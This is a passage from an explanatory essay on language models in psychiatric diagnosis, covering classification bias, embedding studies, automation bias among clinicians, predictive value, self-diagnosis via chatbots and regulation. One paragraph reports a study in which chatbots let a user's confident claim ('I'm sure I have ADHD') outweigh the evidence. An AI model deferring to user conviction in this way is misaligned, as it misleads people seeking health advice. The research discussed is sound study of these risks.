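Even if nobody gives a model the psychiatrist's diagnosis, the model has already learned how psychiatrists divide up mental illness. Kendell and Jablensky describe how funders and journal editors have pressed researchers since 1980 to select patients by the official criteria. Much of the psychiatric literature that language models learn from therefore describes patients already sorted into DSM or ICD categories.

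ICD-10 puts generalised anxiety disorder and depression in different blocks, and thousands of papers treat them as separate conditions, but Kendell and Jablensky cite evidence that their genetic basis is very similar or even indistinguishable. A model that confidently separates them may only be repeating the classification. Its agreement with psychiatrists would show that both had learned the same scheme. That is helpful for applying ICD-10 as written, but it is not evidence that the scheme is right.

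In *Is the Structure of Psychopathology Encoded in Language?* (2026), Whitney Ringwald, Nicholas Eaton and colleagues examined what language models have learned. They compared the models with people's reports of their own symptoms, according to the University of Minnesota's *Beyond Self-Reports*. *Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers wrote a new questionnaire covering 71 kinds of mental health problem, so that no model could have seen data from it. They asked 780 people to complete it and used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways.

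They then grouped the same questions without using anyone's answers. Two language models converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers ran a factor analysis on how similar the embeddings were. They also asked ChatGPT to sort the questions. The groups based on language matched 77% of the groups based on people's answers. They didn't match in 16 cases, apparently because the language-based groups reflected superficial similarities between problems rather than shared psychological causes.

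The study is good evidence that models have learned which problems go together, including for questions they have never seen, but it is much weaker evidence about diagnosis. The people who completed the questionnaire had learned the same language and many of the same ideas about mental illness as the models, so someone who thinks of worry and sleeplessness as a pair may be more likely to report both. The groups of problems are also HiTOP-style dimensions rather than ICD-10 categories. A model that has learned that poor sleep usually accompanies low mood may still be unable to tell whether Marta sleeps badly.

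Data from everyday writing can also depend on the diagnostic manuals. *Uncovering psychopathology structure in the naturalistic language of online mental health communities* used embeddings to compare 87,007 posts from 27 Reddit forums and found groups much like HiTOP's spectra, though the broader factors above them differed. Each forum was dedicated to a particular diagnosis or trait, so the official categories had already shaped the data. Forums can also look alike because their members share jargon or a similar mood, a problem that *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) discusses.

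Evkoski and colleagues (2026) compared a network of disorders drawn from Reddit communities with one based on the ICD's diagnostic criteria. Only 13% of the links appeared in both networks. The two ways of grouping disorders had an agreement score of 0.295, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This shows that discussions of mental illness don't always reproduce the ICD's groupings, but it doesn't prove the ICD wrong, because the result depends heavily on what researchers count as a link.

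Genetics offers a check from outside clinical opinion. *Encoding of pretrained large language models mirrors the genetic architectures* compared embeddings with genetic correlations, which measure how far two traits share the same genetic influences. For questionnaire items on neuroticism, the largest OpenAI model tested captured 51% of the variance in the genetic pattern. For psychiatric disorders, embeddings of the names matched the genetics better than embeddings of the DSM-5 text did. The names may do better because they appear in so many research papers, some of which report that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share genes. A model trained on those papers can't independently confirm their findings.

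## What happens when people act on a model's diagnosis?

In most studies, clinicians who see a model's suggestion diagnose more accurately on average, but they also abandon some correct answers when the model is wrong. Most of this evidence comes from outside psychiatry and from written or simulated cases. People who ask a chatbot directly have no clinician to check the answer, and false alarms are likely to be more common among them.

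### Psychiatric cases with a model's help

Wang and colleagues ran the test closest to ICD-10 practice in PsychBench, where 60 psychiatrists of varying seniority worked with a language model's help. The junior psychiatrists gained most, because the model gave them a fuller list of disorders to consider. The best model had matched the ICD-10 code in only 56% of cases, but suggestions from a model that is often wrong can still remind a doctor of a disorder worth checking. Wang and colleagues nevertheless judged the models not yet adequate for making clinical decisions.

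The 11 psychiatry residents in Seoul also diagnosed more accurately with GPT-4's guidance than without it, and Bang and colleagues found no increase in critical errors. GPT-4 often combined diagnoses that exclude each other, so the residents presumably filtered out many of its mistakes.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. The tool it tested uses BioBERT, a small language model trained on medical text, to label sentences in a child's record with the DSM-5 criteria for autism. A fixed rule then counts the criteria and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two with the tool and two without. They were right in 57% of decisions with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

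By design, the study included cases that the tool got wrong. Clinicians still in training were right 69% of the time when the tool was right and 0% of the time when it was wrong. For fully trained clinicians, the figures were 56% and 67%. The published percentages imply that the 0% comes from just four decisions, which is cause for concern but too few for a reliable estimate. Clinicians were highly confident both when the tool was right and when it was wrong, so their confidence would not have alerted anyone to the errors.

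### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. Marta's psychiatrist would make an error of commission by accepting a model's suggestion of a depressive episode despite a note about nine days of elation. If her record had no such note, failing to ask about mania because the model did not mention it would be an error of omission.

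The most detailed measurements come from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 answers, physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The study had no group that reconsidered the questions without the model, so some of the corrections might have come simply from looking at the question again.

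What the physicians thought of the sources made a large difference.

| | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

There are many chances to make this kind of mistake in psychiatry. A model that suggests a moderate depressive episode (F32.1) for Marta could accurately quote the ICD-10 description of depression, and every quoted symptom would fit her. The diagnosis would still be wrong if she had once been manic.

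Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

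Errors in a model's advice can affect diagnoses even when physicians have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions. Physicians in that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared good advice with bad, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

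### Few trials, and fewer with patients

Randomised trials that include an unaided group have found benefits in general medicine. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI (78 of 120) and 75% with it (105 of 140). After adjustment, the gain was 12 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 23.

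When clinicians see a model's suggestion may not matter much. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), clinicians used a version of GPT customised for collaboration. Their scores were 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the model's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher when it came second. The difference was not significant.

Psychiatry has very little evidence on what happens when people act on a model's diagnosis. In the review by Leung and colleagues, only two of the seven studies that collected new data concerned screening or diagnosis. One found, in a very small sample, that a GPT-based depression screen agreed closely with clinical diagnosis. The other used the emotional tone of short written answers to predict changes in depression. Of the 14 studies on supporting clinicians' decisions, 13 used written cases and one was a simulated training exercise.

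No randomised trial appears to have tested whether showing psychiatrists a language model's ICD-10 diagnosis changes what happens to their patients. The tie-breaking result from Lenz and colleagues came from a simulation in which no clinician saw the model's answer.

### The same model outside the hospital

A model's score in a hospital does not apply to the general public, because positive predictive value (the share of positive diagnoses that are correct) falls as a disorder becomes rarer. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for depression and assesses 1,000 people in each of two settings.

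| | Clinic, 40% depressed | General public, 5% depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, and the model says so | 320 | 40 |
| Not depressed, but the model says so | 60 | 95 |
| Positive answers that are correct | 84% | 30% |
| Negative answers that are wrong | 13% | 1% |

Negative answers are more likely to be correct among the public than in the clinic, mainly because fewer people there are depressed. Leung and colleagues calculated an average sensitivity of 0.83 and an average specificity of 0.77 for GPT-4. At those values, 71% of positive answers would be correct in the clinic and 16% among the public. The averages are very uncertain, so these percentages only illustrate how quickly a somewhat lower specificity adds false alarms.

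People who ask a chatbot what is wrong with them fall between the two columns. They usually have a reason to ask, so disorders will be more common among them than in the general public. But sensitivity and specificity may also change, because these people often have milder symptoms than hospital patients and describe their symptoms without a psychiatrist to help them decide what matters.

### Asking a chatbot what is wrong

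Diagnostic software predates ChatGPT. In *Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, Jungmann, Klan and colleagues (2019) asked two psychotherapists, two psychology students and two laypeople to enter the symptoms from 20 written cases into the health app Ada. The app's diagnoses agreed moderately with the reference diagnoses (kappa = 0.64). All six users took the symptoms from a text that already contained the relevant facts, which is easier than describing one's own symptoms.

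Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots for health advice. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) cites reports from 2025 that 40 million people used ChatGPT for this purpose. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 13.1% of young people in the United States, and 22.2% of those aged 18 or over, had used generative AI for mental health advice. These figures do not show how common self-diagnosis is, because people can ask for advice without asking for a diagnosis.

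A user can also steer the answer by sounding certain, for example by writing "I'm sure I have ADHD", without adding any evidence. In *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao could distinguish stronger evidence from greater user confidence. They used 24 invented adults, some with symptoms compatible with ADHD and others with too little evidence for it, and they call the problems they found "diagnostic boundary failures".

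Patients may then take the model's answer to a psychiatrist. *The Parallel Consultation* describes patients who arrive saying "ChatGPT says that I have bipolar disorder" or asking for lithium by name. The claim may be useful if it leads the psychiatrist to ask about past mania. It can also distort the interview, because a patient who has read a list of manic symptoms may describe ordinary good moods in those terms. Before discussing the diagnosis, the psychiatrist should therefore ask what happened, when, and for how long.

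### Models that grade themselves

Once clinicians use a model's suggestions, the diagnoses they record are no longer an independent test of it. In the six-centre Chinese study, GPT-4.0 matched 71.7% of discharge diagnoses. If doctors at those hospitals had seen its suggestions and accepted half of the ones they would otherwise have rejected, it would have matched about 86%. A later study of the same records would then report higher accuracy, even though the model had not improved.

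The effect resembles that of the copying model in the earlier example, except that here the clinician copies the model. Developers could make the problem worse by training the next model on the resulting records. If the first model tended to miss schizotypal disorder, the records would contain too few cases of it, and the next model would underestimate how common it is.

Most of the seven years covered by the Chinese records came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so this effect can hardly have influenced that study. Researchers who use records from 2025 or 2026 can't rule it out so easily, especially since clinicians may consult chatbots without recording it.

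Hospitals can keep a set of reference diagnoses that a tool hasn't influenced if they plan for it before introducing the tool. They can have clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's suggestion, log every suggestion and whether the clinician accepted it, and have a random sample of patients diagnosed without the tool. Recording the clinician's diagnosis first is the easiest of these steps, but only the sample diagnosed without the tool also keeps it from affecting the clinical notes, because a doctor who expects a suggestion may ask fewer questions and so record fewer facts.

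### What regulators require

In the United States, software intended to diagnose a disease is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, it must let them independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that gives patients a diagnosis.

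The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software keeps these conditions, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements merely because a product offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. This exception will seldom apply to a difficult choice between a depressive episode (F32) and bipolar affective disorder (F31). Independent review is also hard to guarantee with a language model, because its written explanation may not reflect how it reached the diagnosis.

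The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any, although in 2021 it had authorised Canvas Dx, a machine-learning aid for diagnosing autism in young children. In an October 2026 interview, the psychiatrist Christoph Correll said of a decision-support system he is helping to develop that "we are now at least cleared to sell it" (Correll, 2026, *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*). He did not name a regulator, and he said the team would need more evidence to claim that the system is better than usual care.

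The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An outside body must assess such devices before sale, and this requirement also makes an AI device "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act gives the developer further duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For medical devices, these duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

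Both systems regulate a product largely according to what its manufacturer says it is for. A company that sells a psychiatric diagnosis tool has to meet the rules for medical devices, but a general-purpose chatbot can largely fall outside them if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, even when millions of people use it for that.

### Where psychiatrists are scarce

The case for using models now is strongest where few people can see a psychiatrist. Sun and colleagues point out that many countries have fewer than five psychiatrists per 100,000 people. For many patients there, the realistic alternative to a model's suggestion is a long wait or a general doctor with little psychiatric training, so a model can help them even if it diagnoses less well than a specialist.

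A model with a low positive predictive value can still help a clinic decide whom to see first. In the example with 5% prevalence, the model labels 135 of 1,000 people as depressed. If the clinic fills 50 appointments from this group, about 15 of those patients will be depressed, compared with two or three if it picks 50 people at random from all 1,000. But if the clinic treats all 135 as having depression, it will give 95 people a wrong diagnosis and perhaps a drug they don't need.

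The case for waiting is that the places with the greatest need have the weakest evidence. Leung and colleagues found that almost half of the studies came from North America and that most were in English. They rated the certainty of the evidence on diagnosis as low and concluded that it does not support routine unsupervised use. Presacan and colleagues likewise warn that good results on their benchmark would not show that a model can safely diagnose patients on its own. A service with few psychiatrists has few people who can notice a wrong suggestion, and the studies of trainees and inexperienced radiologists suggest that the remaining staff would be the most likely to follow it.

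Both arguments are compatible with a more limited use, in which the model gathers the history and the clinician makes the diagnosis. Correll describes avatars that interview patients at home before a visit, and a system that must ask questions instead of making a recommendation when it lacks information, such as whether the patient has ever been manic. Even a needless question takes only a minute, which is little compared with the years of wrong treatment that a wrong diagnosis can lead to. This design still needs testing, since the models in the Romanian study rarely asked for more information unless the prompt suggested it.

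Correll also reports, from work with the Mayo Clinic involving 40,000 patients, that patients had better outcomes when their clinicians had happened to choose the treatment the system now suggests. This doesn't show that following the system helps, because clinicians may choose standard treatments for patients who are easier to treat. A trial could test this by randomly assigning clinics to use the system or not, then comparing their patients' outcomes a year later.
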